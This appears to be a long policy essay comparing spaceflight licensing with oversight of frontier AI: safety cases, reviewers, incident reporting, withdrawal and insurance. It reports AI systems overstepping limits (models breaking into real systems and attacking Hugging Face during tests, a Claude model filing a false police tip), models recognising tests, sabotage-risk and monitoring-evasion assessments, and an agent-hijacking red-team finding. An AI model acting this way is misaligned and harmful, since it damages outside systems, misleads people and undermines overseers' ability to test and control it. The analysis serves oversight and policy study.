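The developer begins by hiring a red team, people who attack a system to test it, and measures how much effort they need to get past the safeguards. It accepts that somebody will eventually succeed and asks how long that takes, rather than counting refusals.

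It then puts the result into a model of "uplift", the additional help criminals would get. Many people who might misuse an AI model would give up long before a professional red team does, so safeguards that only slow people down can still prevent most of the harm.

The developer keeps measuring risk after release. If somebody finds an easier way past the safeguards, the estimated risk goes up, and the developer has to respond before the estimate crosses the threshold. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* allows one month for this, which it describes as an arbitrary stand-in for the time a developer conservatively expects to need.

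That month can matter more than the original test. Suppose that 1,000 people try to misuse the model each year, evenly spread over the year. The red team needs 40 hours to break the safeguards, and only 2% of these people would persist that long, so 20 get help from the model. Then somebody publishes a method that takes one hour, which half of them are willing to spend. If the developer takes a month to fix the problem, about 42 people use the new method in that month, and the total for the year is about 60 instead of 20. If the fix takes three months, the total is about 140.

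These numbers are invented. A real developer would need real ones, and the share of criminals who persist for 40 hours is much harder to find than the population of Virginia. The argument also depends on the developer being able to change the safeguards. It would fail if someone stole the weights or the developer published them, because the developer could no longer watch for new attacks or respond to them.

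The main improvement over METEOR's approval is that the safety argument is still reviewed after the decision. The office could approve the capsule once because the facts behind its analysis would hardly change before the landing. People can learn to get around a model's safeguards, so an estimate of how long those safeguards will hold needs regular checking.

Developers have also begun to publish arguments about their own models. In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 model would sabotage its users' work. The company was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". This may well have been right, but the conclusion did not include a numerical probability. Two reviewers could accept it and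 still disagree about the probability by a factor of a thousand, and neither could check it against a numerical limit.

### Confirmation bias

The best-known objection to safety cases is that they encourage confirmation bias. People asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop when they have enough. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued that engineers should instead try to show how a system could be dangerous.

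In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the work largely as paperwork, so they missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

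Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter and easier to understand, so that the people writing them would concentrate on what could go wrong. Defenders of safety cases for AI can similarly reply that the method can be improved. A developer can ask one team to write the strongest case that the model is dangerous, list in advance the findings that would defeat its own safety argument, and give outsiders the evidence.

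The reply is reasonable, partly because the alternatives are biased in the same way. SpaceX's casualty estimate for Dragon was a calculation rather than a written argument, and it was still less than half of the FAA's. A written argument at least lets critics see which assumptions to challenge. But this protects the public only if some critic has enough access and expertise to challenge them, and the developer has a reason to listen.

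*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises the AI version of the method on other grounds. It argues that much of the work on aligning models with their developers' intentions borrows the name and basic idea of safety cases but departs from established practice, and pays too little attention to using them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. The Nimrod shows why this matters. Decades of flying had given people confidence in the aircraft, but it still needed to be re-examined as it aged. A developer that writes its safety case only for a model's release, and then changes the model every few weeks, would make the same mistake, and its case would go out of date much sooner.

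### What Europe and California require on paper

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has a chapter on safety and security for the most capable models. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the duties in the AI Act behind it are compulsory, and following the code is one way to show compliance. A company that signs has to produce two main documents:

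- A framework, which explains how the company assesses and reduces severe risks. It has to define levels of risk and say which of them would be unacceptable.
- A model report, which applies the framework to a particular model. It describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable.

The model report is the closer of the two documents to a safety case. Both go to the European Commission's AI Office. The company sets its own risk levels, defined mainly by what a model can do, and decides for itself whether the model is acceptable. It does not need the AI Office to approve the report before release, although the office can ask questions, evaluate the model and take action later.

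SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of those risks and of how far outsiders took part in it. They must regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

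The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, and a large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a fine of up to $1 million. But no one has to approve a developer's framework or report, so a developer that honestly publishes a weak safety argument can release its model the same day.

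## Who checks the developer's work

An honest developer can still overlook a flaw in its own safety argument, so somebody else has to look for it. The office that reviewed METEOR redid the most doubtful parts of the company's analysis. In 2013 its successor, AST, excused the builder of SpaceShipTwo, an experimental rocket plane, from analysing human error, and the following year a co-pilot's error destroyed the vehicle.

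### METEOR: two analyses and a long silence

The company first planned to spin METEOR at about 75 revolutions a minute all the way through the atmosphere. Nobody could be sure the capsule would stay stable, so the office commissioned two analyses of its own, using different methods. In one, an analyst varied the main features of the capsule and its flight to see how its behaviour changed. Gress believed this person was from Princeton and had supported NASA on its first two crewed capsules, Mercury and Gemini. In the other, engineers simulated the air flowing round the capsule and the forces on its structure. The two sides did not talk to each other.

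Both found that the capsule would wobble as it fell, with its axis tracing a cone. The office had these results before the company had finished its own analysis, and it kept quiet. Weeks later, the company explained that its analysis was late because it had to redesign the capsule and add the cables to stop the spin.

By saying nothing about the wobble, the office learned about the company as well as the capsule. If it had pointed out the wobble, the engineers would have fixed it, and the office would not have known whether they could find the next fault by themselves. Staying silent meant some weeks of work on a design that the office knew was flawed. That was acceptable because the review ran alongside development for at least two years, and the office could still have spoken up long before the launch.

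The agreement between the two analyses was also better evidence because the analysts had not conferred. A mistake in one method was unlikely to appear in the other, and neither analyst could have persuaded the other.

The office had only about 14 people, so it spent several million dollars on contractors for a mission whose rocket and support services cost $20 million. Kaman Sciences worked on the orbit, the Research Triangle Institute on the motor and electronics, and the Aerospace Corporation and Futron on operations. Another firm, ICF, made sure each team's discoveries reached the others. During the review, the office asked Mitre, the FAA's research contractor, to examine its approach. Mitre approved of it but was surprised that the office managed with so few resources.

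Reviewers attended the main tests, including the vacuum and vibration tests of the hardware. They would have gone anyway, but their attendance mattered more because the company lacked written test plans.

Any reviewer could also raise a safety alert, even about somebody else's area. The reviewer put the concern in writing and sent it to senior management, which decided whether to take it to the company. Reviewers did this several times.

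This account comes from the manager who ran the review, speaking from memory seven years after it ended. A programme veteran in the audience backed him up and praised the "small, scrappy team of regulators". But neither was likely to dwell on what a junior reviewer had found frustrating.

### SpaceShipTwo: the analysis that AST waived

Scaled Composites, an aircraft builder, was developing SpaceShipTwo to carry Virgin Galactic's customers to the edge of space. A larger aircraft carried SpaceShipTwo to about 46,400 feet (14 kilometres) and released it, and SpaceShipTwo then fired its rocket. To slow down on the way back, it would use a system called the feather, which rotated its twin tail booms upwards by 60 degrees.

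On a test flight on 31 October 2014, the co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it just after 0.8. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight, Scaled Composites SpaceShipTwo*, the forces on the feather near the speed of sound were too great for the mechanism that held it down. The feather opened by itself, and the vehicle broke up about 13 seconds after its release. Alsbury died and the pilot was seriously injured.

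The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled's failure to protect against a single human error. SpaceNews reported from the Board's July 2015 meeting that some of the company's engineers and pilots knew, at least informally, that unlocking the feather too early would be catastrophic. But Scaled had not included that error in its formal analysis.

AST had allowed the flight under an experimental permit, which lasts a year. An applicant for a permit must identify hazards, reduce them and check that its precautions work. In July 2013 the FAA waived this requirement for hazards caused by human and software errors. According to its notice in the Federal Register (2013), Scaled had left these errors out of its hazard analysis because it believed its precautions would prevent the hazards. That reasoning was circular, since the analysis was meant to find out whether the precautions covered every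 serious error.

The FAA accepted the precautions as a substitute for the analysis. The pilots trained in a simulator that ran 1.4 times faster than real flight. Scaled changed only one thing between test flights, and crews in other aircraft flew alongside to look for problems. One pilot could correct the other's mistake, and the permit did not last long enough for many small errors to build up. The agency did not ask whether some mistakes would leave the second pilot no time to correct them, though it might have done so if it had required the analysis.

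The best reason for the waiver was the remote location. About 450 people lived in the 140 square miles where SpaceShipTwo would fire its rocket. If falling wreckage endangered 1,000 square metres in total, and people were spread evenly, about one such accident in 800 would hurt somebody on the ground.

*Pieces of falling spaceship barely missed people, new evidence shows* (Los Angeles Times, 2015) reports that part of the cockpit left a crater nine feet (nearly three metres) wide at the edge of a road where two trucks had passed each other seconds before. A detour had made the road busier than usual. Students found smaller pieces at a school about 30 miles away. The debris injured nobody, but the near miss suggests that a mistake in the cockpit endangered people on the ground as well as the crew.

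### What AST's own reviewers had said

Terry Hardy, a safety consultant, had worked for the FAA on Scaled's permits since 2011. He told investigators he had warned the agency for years that Scaled had not considered all the risks, and described his efforts as "spinning my wheels". Thomas Martin, a senior safety engineer at AST, said managers often overruled the technical staff. Managers read every question before it went to Scaled and decided whether it was "too detailed" or "too penetrating". Martin recalled one manager's view that a company flying in the middle of nowhere did not really need to meet the regulations.

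The FAA said it screened questions to avoid burdening companies with matters that did not directly affect public safety. This is a real concern for an agency with no power to regulate the safety of the people on board. But human error was a poor subject to exclude, because the same mistake could kill the crew and drop wreckage on a road.

The agency eventually agreed with Hardy that Scaled was not following the rules. It then waived them, although Scaled's executives told investigators that they had not asked for a waiver and that nobody had told them they needed one. SpaceX at least had to argue for Dragon's waivers. If AST had sent Scaled's application back, the company would have had to write down what could go wrong if a pilot made a mistake, and several people there already knew of one such danger.

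AST's reviewers also felt rushed. The law gave them 120 days to decide on a permit. They could pause the deadline if they needed more information, but according to the NTSB's final report, as quoted by SpaceNews, AST seldom did so and had not done so for Scaled's first application or its renewal. One evaluator described "a lot of pressure, political pressure" to issue permits, even when the reviewers were uncomfortable. The NTSB did not identify the source of the pressure, and industry representatives said they had seen no sign of it. Christopher Hart, the NTSB's chairman, thought the staff meant the deadline and the difficulty of separating public safety from the success of the mission. On that reading, a legal deadline and cautious managers were enough to create the pressure without any politician intervening.

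The METEOR office had also sent its reviewers' comments through a manager, for much the same reason. But METEOR's reviewers had results from their own analyses, and they could issue a written alert that senior managers had to consider. It would have been hard for a manager to dismiss a wobble that two separate analysts had found. Hardy and Martin could show that part of Scaled's analysis was missing, but they had no comparable result to show that the gap was dangerous.

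The NTSB approved ten recommendations, eight of them for the FAA. It wanted guidance on human error for crewed vehicles, better communication between AST's staff and applicants, discussions with companies while they were still designing their vehicles, and a database of lessons from accidents. The NTSB is not a regulator, as its chairman acknowledged in a statement published by SpaceNews, so it could not force the FAA to act. It reported that AST had begun to introduce a formal system for managing safety.

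### A bigger office with more to do

In 2015 AST had a budget of $16.6 million, and one employee described the workload as "never less than moderate". The office has grown since then, and according to the Congressional Research Service it had 158 staff in August 2024, of whom slightly more than 100 (65–70%) worked on licensing. But the FAA's *The Star Power Behind a Commercial Space Launch License* reported that commercial space operations had grown by 30 to 40% a year since 2020, a rate that doubles their number every two to three years. Licences that cover many flights reduce some of the added work, since AST does not repeat the whole review for each flight.

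Expertise is as much of a problem as staff numbers, because applicants choose their own methods. In 2023 a working group of the industry's advisory committee complained that AST lacked the expertise to assess new methods and compensated by demanding more detailed documents in its preferred formats. In the case of SpaceShipTwo, the NTSB thought AST had been too lenient because it was unfamiliar with human error. Inexperienced reviewers can therefore be too strict or too lenient.

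Companies have asked for a bigger regulator. A SpaceX vice president told a Senate committee in October 2023 that Congress should double AST's funding. But many companies oppose paying for the regulator through fees, which they say would be hard on new entrants, so taxpayers still fund it.

The industry's wishes also influenced the choice of regulator. Gress recalled that in the early 1980s the Department of Commerce wanted the job, while companies worried about the FAA's rigour. As Gress understood it, the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, promised to keep the new office out of the FAA, and it stayed out until 1995.

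The office has always had a duty to promote spaceflight. In the SpaceShipTwo waiver, the FAA counted economic growth and trips for space tourists as serving the public interest. Hardy thought the agency was struggling with its two tasks and asked, "How do you balance those two?"

Promoting the industry can improve a safety review. The METEOR office used its position to obtain tracking data from the military, which helped the company and also made the landing more accurate. Promotion becomes dangerous when the quickest way to help an applicant is to excuse it from a rule. Moving AST out of the FAA, as some have proposed, would not alone solve this, because AST would keep its duty to promote the industry.

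### Who gets to look inside an AI company

The two best-known government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute. In 2025 both worked with developers by agreement, at public expense, and neither could stop a release.

OpenAI described some of their work that September. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers had at first thought harmless. CAISI combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take over a user's session in about half of its attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

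The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025, about two months before the company released the agent. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased versions of the safeguards, let it switch some of them off and showed it the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. Outsiders could hardly have done this through the public product, because an attacker who sees only a refusal does not know which safeguard caused it.

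CAISI has a dual role similar to AST's. It is part of the Department of Commerce, which also tasked it with guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation.

Developers have also let private reviewers examine their work, chiefly the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. For its first review of a risk report by Anthropic, in October 2025, METR (2025) received drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. It judged the redactions justified on balance, which readers of the public version could not have determined for themselves.

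A second review, which METR (2026) published in March, examined Anthropic's February report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. However, it had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected that there might be more. It also worried that the model had recognised some of the tests.

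These reviews began with a document the developer had written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR made its own assessment of the risks from AI that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It had more direct access to confidential information than in its earlier work, and more freedom over what it published. METR concluded that it would be very hard for the models of the time to disable or fool the companies' monitoring, according to a METR progress report (2026). But it expected rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without permission, to become considerably harder to stop within months. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

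All of this depended on the companies' consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

### A survey of sixteen employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this ability, so those tests could no longer show that the model lacked it. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, with modest improvements to its tools.

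The survey's lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance of less than 50%, so people who put the chance at 45% and at 0.1% would have ticked the same box. Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the people who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) sets out what was wrong with this:

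- One of the five had never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic got in touch. The company had counted a missing answer as a no.
- Employees might feel under pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct conversation. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, but it had received only summaries of the messages.
- The survey's introduction told people that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher level of danger in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".
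- People are poor judges of how much AI affects their work. In METR's own trial in 2025, experienced programmers thought that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when in fact they had taken 19% longer.
- An AI system could speed up research dangerously without replacing anybody completely, for example if it ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction.

The last objection is the most serious, because even a perfect survey would not have answered it. The objection about judgement is weaker than it looks. The programmers had overestimated how much AI helped them, and the same mistake in Anthropic's survey would have made the model look more dangerous than it was. This is a reason to distrust the survey answers, but not to think they understated the danger.

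METR also wanted Anthropic to argue for its assumption that automation would reach AI research before other dangerous fields. METR thought this was likely but did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in biological weapons and cybersecurity.

The official review began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small team at METR a confidential supplement to the report. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, though it removed none, and could also veto publication. METR wanted future agreements to allow only the removal of sensitive information.

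METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion of Anthropic's report but found its evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had credibly reported Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research, although the public had been using it for months.

METR's review improved the report, since METR expected Anthropic to correct the description of the survey. Anthropic's veto over publication is a bigger problem for readers than for METR. Readers can see that the company allowed a critical review to appear, but if it had blocked a more critical one, they might never have known what was in it.

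### What a reviewer can refuse

| | METEOR | SpaceShipTwo | METR on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Small staff with specialist contractors | Weak on human error | Strong on AI research, weaker on other fields |
| Access | The company's analyses and its major tests | Answers to the questions that managers let through | A confidential supplement, staff to question and METR's own tests |
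| Time | At least two years, during development | 120 days for each application | Seven weeks, after release |
| Independence | Publicly funded, with a duty to promote | Publicly funded, with a duty to promote | Outside the company, which could veto publication |
| Power to refuse | Could block the launch | Could refuse the permit | None |

Expertise and access are the easiest of these for AI reviewers to match. Because models are cheap to test, an AI regulator could even improve on METEOR's two analyses. Suppose it hires two teams to look for ways around a model's safeguards without conferring. The first finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, including 6 that the first also found. The second team has found half of the first team's flaws, which suggests that it finds about half of all flaws, so there are probably about 20. Together the teams have found 16, so about 4 probably remain undiscovered.

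The estimate will be too low if some flaws are hard for every team to find, and it is useless if the teams have shared their results. But it gives the regulator a rough idea of how many flaws remain undiscovered, which it could not get from a single team, however good. If the regulator then waits to see which of the 16 flaws appear in the developer's own report, it can also judge the developer, as the office judged METEOR's engineers.

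Any wait for the review would have to last days rather than weeks. METR's review was already out of date in one respect when it was published. It covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models but, according to a footnote, not Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model. A reviewer who starts only when the developer has finished its report will often be studying a model that is no longer the latest. METEOR's reviewers avoided this by working alongside the designers, and they agreed that if the company delivered something a week late near the end, the decision would probably come a week later. SpaceShipTwo's reviewers had a similar power to pause the review period and did not use it.

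A reviewer's independence depends partly on who can silence or replace them. Private reviewers, including the licensed verification bodies proposed in the FRONTIER Act, would be in a weak position if developers could choose them, pay them and veto their findings. Public funding stops developers from choosing and paying reviewers, but it does not remove the pressure that Hardy and Martin described. A regulator could reduce that pressure by publishing its reviewers' objections alongside its decision, so that a manager who overruled them would have to explain why.

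The power to refuse would have made the most difference to METR's review. METR could accept Anthropic's conclusion partly because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for months without showing the feared ability. A regulator deciding before release would not have had that evidence, only the survey and whatever tests it could run itself. If those tests had not settled the matter, it should have told Anthropic to return with a better argument. SpaceX needed a waiver to fly Dragon after the FAA calculated a higher risk than the company had, but Anthropic did not need METR's approval to sell Opus 4.6.

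## Conditions, incidents and liability after approval

The FAA keeps some control over a spacecraft operator after it grants a licence. The operator has to obey the licence's conditions, report problems and carry insurance, and the agency can ground the spacecraft after an accident.

### The conditions on Dragon

From November 2022, the FAA's *License Order No. RLO 20-007A (Rev 4)* set the conditions for returning Dragon 2 to Earth. Dragon 2 is the later version of the capsule, which can also carry people. According to the FAA, SpaceX had moved Dragon to a licence under Part 450 by the deadline of 9 March 2026, but the order is still a good example of the obligations an operator accepts.

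Under the order, re-entry began with the final health check before the braking burn. It ended after splashdown, once there was no sign of toxic substances or unfired explosives and the recovery team could approach the capsule. In 2010 the FAA treated Dragon's health check as an event between launch and re-entry, and used it to justify separate risk limits. By 2022 the final check counted as part of re-entry, so the licence covered it.

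The licence lasted two years, or until 18 months after the launch of the last Dragon it covered, if that came sooner. The capsule could return only from an orbit tilted at 51.6 degrees to the equator, and only to places in the Atlantic or the Gulf that SpaceX had named in its application. SpaceX also had to operate the vehicle and run its safety programme as it had described them to the FAA, and it needed written approval for any change. This condition made the company's safety argument binding. For example, if an applicant tells the FAA that its capsule will carry four times the propellant it needs, it cannot later cut that to twice as much without approval.

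The FAA licence covered NASA's crewed missions in November 2020. The agency added cargo missions three weeks later, the private Inspiration4 mission in September 2021, and private crewed missions in general in March 2022.

Within three weeks of each re-entry, SpaceX had to send the FAA a summary of any anomalies that could affect public safety or harm the environment. For the Falcon 9 rocket, the FAA's *License Order No. LLO 18-105A (Rev 7)* instead generally required SpaceX to identify any safety-related anomaly from an earlier launch at least 15 days before the next flight, which gave the agency time to object.

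### Grounding Starship

Starship is the very large rocket that SpaceX is developing to be fully reusable. On its 12th test flight, on 22 May 2026, the booster failed to complete the burn meant to turn it back towards its landing area and hit the Gulf hard. The FAA halted further flights until SpaceX had investigated, as Spaceflight Now reported in *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026).

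The company led the investigation and the FAA oversaw it. On 13 July the agency accepted the findings and closed the case. According to Xinhua's *SpaceX targets Thursday for new Starship flight test* (2026), the final report listed two probable root causes: heat had affected parts of the propulsion system during ascent, and the engine alarms had the wrong settings. SpaceX identified four corrective actions, including changes to hardware and software. Starship flew again on 24 July, and Aviation Week's *SpaceX Nails Test Objectives For Starship-Super Heavy Flight 13* (2026) describes that flight as a success.

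The investigation therefore kept Starship on the ground for 52 days. It makes sense for the company to lead the investigation, because it has the flight data and the engineers who understand the vehicle. But it also wants to fly again soon, so a lot depends on whether FAA staff would notice if its explanation were merely convenient.

A halt can also end before the investigation does. FOX 4's *FAA closes investigation of January SpaceX Starship explosion* says the FAA can either accept the mishap report or make a "return to flight determination". After Starship's seventh flight exploded in January 2025, SpaceX told the agency that it had taken 11 corrective actions, and the FAA let the eighth flight go ahead in March while the investigation was still open. That flight exploded too, during a similar phase, according to Reuters' *US FAA closes one of two SpaceX Starship probes*. The second explosion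 shows that a list of completed corrective actions is weak evidence that a new vehicle will work. It doesn't prove that the FAA was wrong to allow the flight, since the agency's job is to protect the public, not the rocket, and two explosions at similar times can have different causes.

The explosions also endangered people in aircraft. *We're Too Close to the Debris* (Vogell, Philip and Waldron, 2026) reports that pilots had to change course suddenly to avoid falling debris. One aircraft with 283 passengers was running low on fuel, so its pilot declared an emergency and flew through a designated debris zone to reach an airport. The law lets the government suspend or revoke a licence when public safety requires it, but neither the FAA nor the Secretary of Transportation tried to do so.

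The FAA's licence for Starship's first flight, in April 2023, covered only one launch, which made it simpler for the agency to make SpaceX fix what had gone wrong. To fly again, SpaceX had to apply for a modification and, as the FAA told the company in a letter, show that it had carried out the corrective actions. Under a licence for many flights, the agency has to step in to stop the next one.

### A penalty of $633,009

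The FAA can also penalise an operator that breaks the terms of its licence, even if no accident results. In September 2024 it proposed civil penalties of $633,009 against SpaceX over two launches in 2023 (FAA, 2024). It sought $175,000 for each of two alleged violations in June, after SpaceX had asked to change its communications plan for launches from Cape Canaveral. The remaining $283,009 was for a July launch from the Kennedy Space Center, for which SpaceX used a new fuel depot without the agency's approval.

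SpaceX essentially argued that it had told the FAA about the changes in advance and the FAA hadn't stopped it, according to Payload's *SpaceX vs. FAA*. This is a poor defence for the July launch because, according to the FAA's notice to the company (2024), the agency told SpaceX on 26 July that it would not approve the fuel depot in time. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, suggested that the penalties were political and promised to sue, as The Star reported in *FAA seeks to fine SpaceX $633,000 over 2023 launch requirements* (2024). The company had 30 days to respond. More than two years later, no outcome appears to be public, so the penalty is best described as proposed.

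The amount would hardly have deterred SpaceX. It is about 0.5% of the average price per flight in NASA's first order of Dragon cargo flights, which was about $133 million. Grounding a vehicle for weeks is a much stronger sanction. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is similar to SpaceX's penalty, but the law gives the state no equivalent power to take a model out of use.

### Maximum probable loss

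The government makes operators carry insurance partly to protect itself. Under United Nations treaties of 1967 and 1972, the United States is liable if a launch from its territory damages something on the ground or an aircraft in flight, even if someone else was at fault. The operator's policy therefore has to cover the government as well.

Gress described the method in another of his 2002 lectures. Some launch ranges had wanted operators to insure against the maximum possible loss, which they could find by adding up the value of everything nearby. The office preferred the maximum probable loss, because no single accident could destroy everything at once. For people and property unconnected with the launch, it worked like this:

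1. List the possible accidents, with the probability of each and the number of people it would hurt.
2. Count each casualty as $3 million and add the damage to property.
3. Find the smallest amount that the loss has less than a 1 in 10 million chance of exceeding.

Suppose a launch has a 1 in 100,000 chance of injuring one person (costing $3 million), a 1 in 5 million chance of injuring 40 ($120 million) and a 1 in 50 million chance of injuring 300 ($900 million). The chance of losing more than $3 million is about 2.2 in 10 million, which is too high for $3 million of insurance to be enough. The chance of losing more than $120 million is 0.2 in 10 million, so the operator has to insure for $120 million.

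For government property, and for government employees and contractors at the range, the office used a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Gress warned against simply insuring the most expensive building that a rocket had at least that chance of hitting. If ten buildings each face a 1 in 1 million risk, the chance of hitting one of them is 1 in 100,000, so together they meet the threshold even though none does alone.

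The office also used judgement in setting METEOR's figure of about $15 million. It put the chance of METEOR hurting anybody at about 7 in 100 million, below the threshold of 1 in 10 million. Applied strictly, the threshold would have required no cover for injuries, yet $15 million would have paid for five casualties. Gress did not explain the figure in detail, but he said the office tended to set a minimum when an analysis showed only one or two casualties, because a single claim could be unusually large. For Dragon 2, a much larger vehicle with propellant on board, the FAA required $390 million, about 26 times as much. SpaceX had to keep that cover for up to 18 months if an abort left the capsule in orbit.

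In 2002 the law capped the required insurance at $500 million for outsiders and $100 million for government property. If outsiders' claims exceeded the insured amount, the government could pay up to $1.5 billion more, but only if Congress voted the money. If Congress refused, the company had to pay. The government also gave up any claim for damage to its own property above the insured amount, and the companies involved in a launch agreed not to sue one another. This arrangement was due to expire at the end of 2004, but Congress later extended it.

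Insurance requirements can make an operator more careful. Gress remembered a licensee that had planned a hazardous job in a very expensive government building, but moved it to a cheaper building after seeing how much insurance the original plan would require.

### A thousand operations without a public injury

By August 2025 companies had carried out 1,000 launches and re-entries under FAA licences or permits. The first took place in 1989, and it took 32 years to reach 500 and another four to reach 1,000. The FAA's *1000 Commercial Space Operations Fact Sheet* reports that none had killed or injured a member of the public. That record doesn't cover crew, so it excludes Michael Alsbury's death in SpaceShipTwo.

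If companies kept up the rate of fiscal year 2025, when the FAA authorised 204 operations, the total would have reached about 1,270 by early December 2026.

A record of 1,000 operations without a casualty gives 95% confidence, by the formula for tests without a failure, that fewer than about 1 in 330 operations hurts anyone. With 1,270 operations, the figure is about 1 in 420. The FAA's limit of 100 casualties per million missions is far stricter. If each accident hurt one person, the limit would equal one accident in 10,000 missions, and operators would need about 30,000 missions without a casualty to confirm with the same confidence that they were below it. That would take about 147 years at 204 missions a year. Even if the real risk had been ten times the limit, the first 1,000 operations would still have had a 37% chance of hurting nobody.

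The record is even less informative about the risk of a rare disaster. If each mission had a one in a million chance of an accident that killed 1,000 people, the expected casualties would be ten times the limit, but the chance of 1,000 missions without such an accident would still be 99.9%. The record also combines 31 operators with very different vehicles, so years of good landings by one capsule are little evidence of a new rocket's safety.

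Regulators can learn more from near misses than from injuries because near misses are more common. Neither the airliner that flew through a debris zone nor the SpaceShipTwo wreckage that landed beside two trucks injured anyone, so a regulator that looked only at injuries would learn nothing from either.

### Finding out what a model has done

An AI licence could expand in stages, as Dragon's did, with publication of the weights coming last, if at all. Each stage would provide evidence for the next, but that evidence would be biased because selected customers are usually the people least likely to misuse a model. A trial without incidents would therefore show more about the risk of accidents than about the risk of criminal use.

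It also matters whether anyone would notice an incident. A booster that crashes into the Gulf is hard to miss, and its operator records data throughout the flight. AI incidents can be harder to notice, as several in 2026 showed. In July, models that OpenAI was testing, including GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked Hugging Face, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models*. Between late July and early September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given them access to the internet.

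In October Anthropic disclosed more cases from its evaluations and internal use. In one case, a small Claude model sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked it as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This was much like grounding a rocket, except that the company made the decision itself.

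A three-week deadline like Dragon's would not have solved this problem. Dragon's deadline runs from re-entry, which has a known date. If an AI developer's deadline runs from the day it discovers an incident, a developer that seldom checks for incidents will have few to report. A regulator could instead require developers to search their records at fixed intervals and report the results, even when they find nothing. It could also specify which records to keep, such as every connection that a model under test makes to an outside system.

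### Withdrawing a model

A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers within minutes, or disable only part of it, such as its internet access. The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. Withdrawal mainly harms customers who have come to depend on the model, and developers can reduce that harm by keeping an older model available.

None of this works for published weights, because people can run their own copies without contacting the developer. The developer cannot see what these users do, close their accounts or make them install a safer version, and users can train the model further to remove its refusals. Grounding works for spacecraft because the operator has to return to the same agency before the next flight, whereas the next person to use published weights may be a stranger in another country. A regulator should therefore expect stronger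 evidence before it allows publication.

### Who would pay for an AI disaster

The government calculates how much insurance a launch company must carry and may help with losses above that amount. AI developers have no similar arrangement. People harmed by a model generally have to sue. Some insurers cover mistakes by AI systems, but others have tried to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

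The FAA's calculation would be difficult to copy for AI. It requires estimating a loss so large that the chance of exceeding it is only 1 in 10 million. That is hard even for a rocket, and estimates of harm from AI can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Many customers could also suffer losses at once. If a flaw in one model cost each of 10,000 customers $1 million, claims would total $10 billion, 20 times the $500 million ceiling for a launch.

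NASA's older practice would be easier to adapt. Before the present system, it required commercial launch customers to buy $500 million of insurance, or as much as they could get at a reasonable price. A regulator could set a fixed sum without knowing any probabilities, and insurers would have a reason to examine the developer's safeguards. But a developer with a safer model would benefit only if the insurer charged it less. Published weights would be a problem here too, because copies of a model can remain in use indefinitely, whereas Dragon's insurer knew that its exposure after an abort would end within 18 months.

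### Two bills in Congress

Two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would create some of these duties. In late June Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act, which would make developers report safety incidents involving their models.

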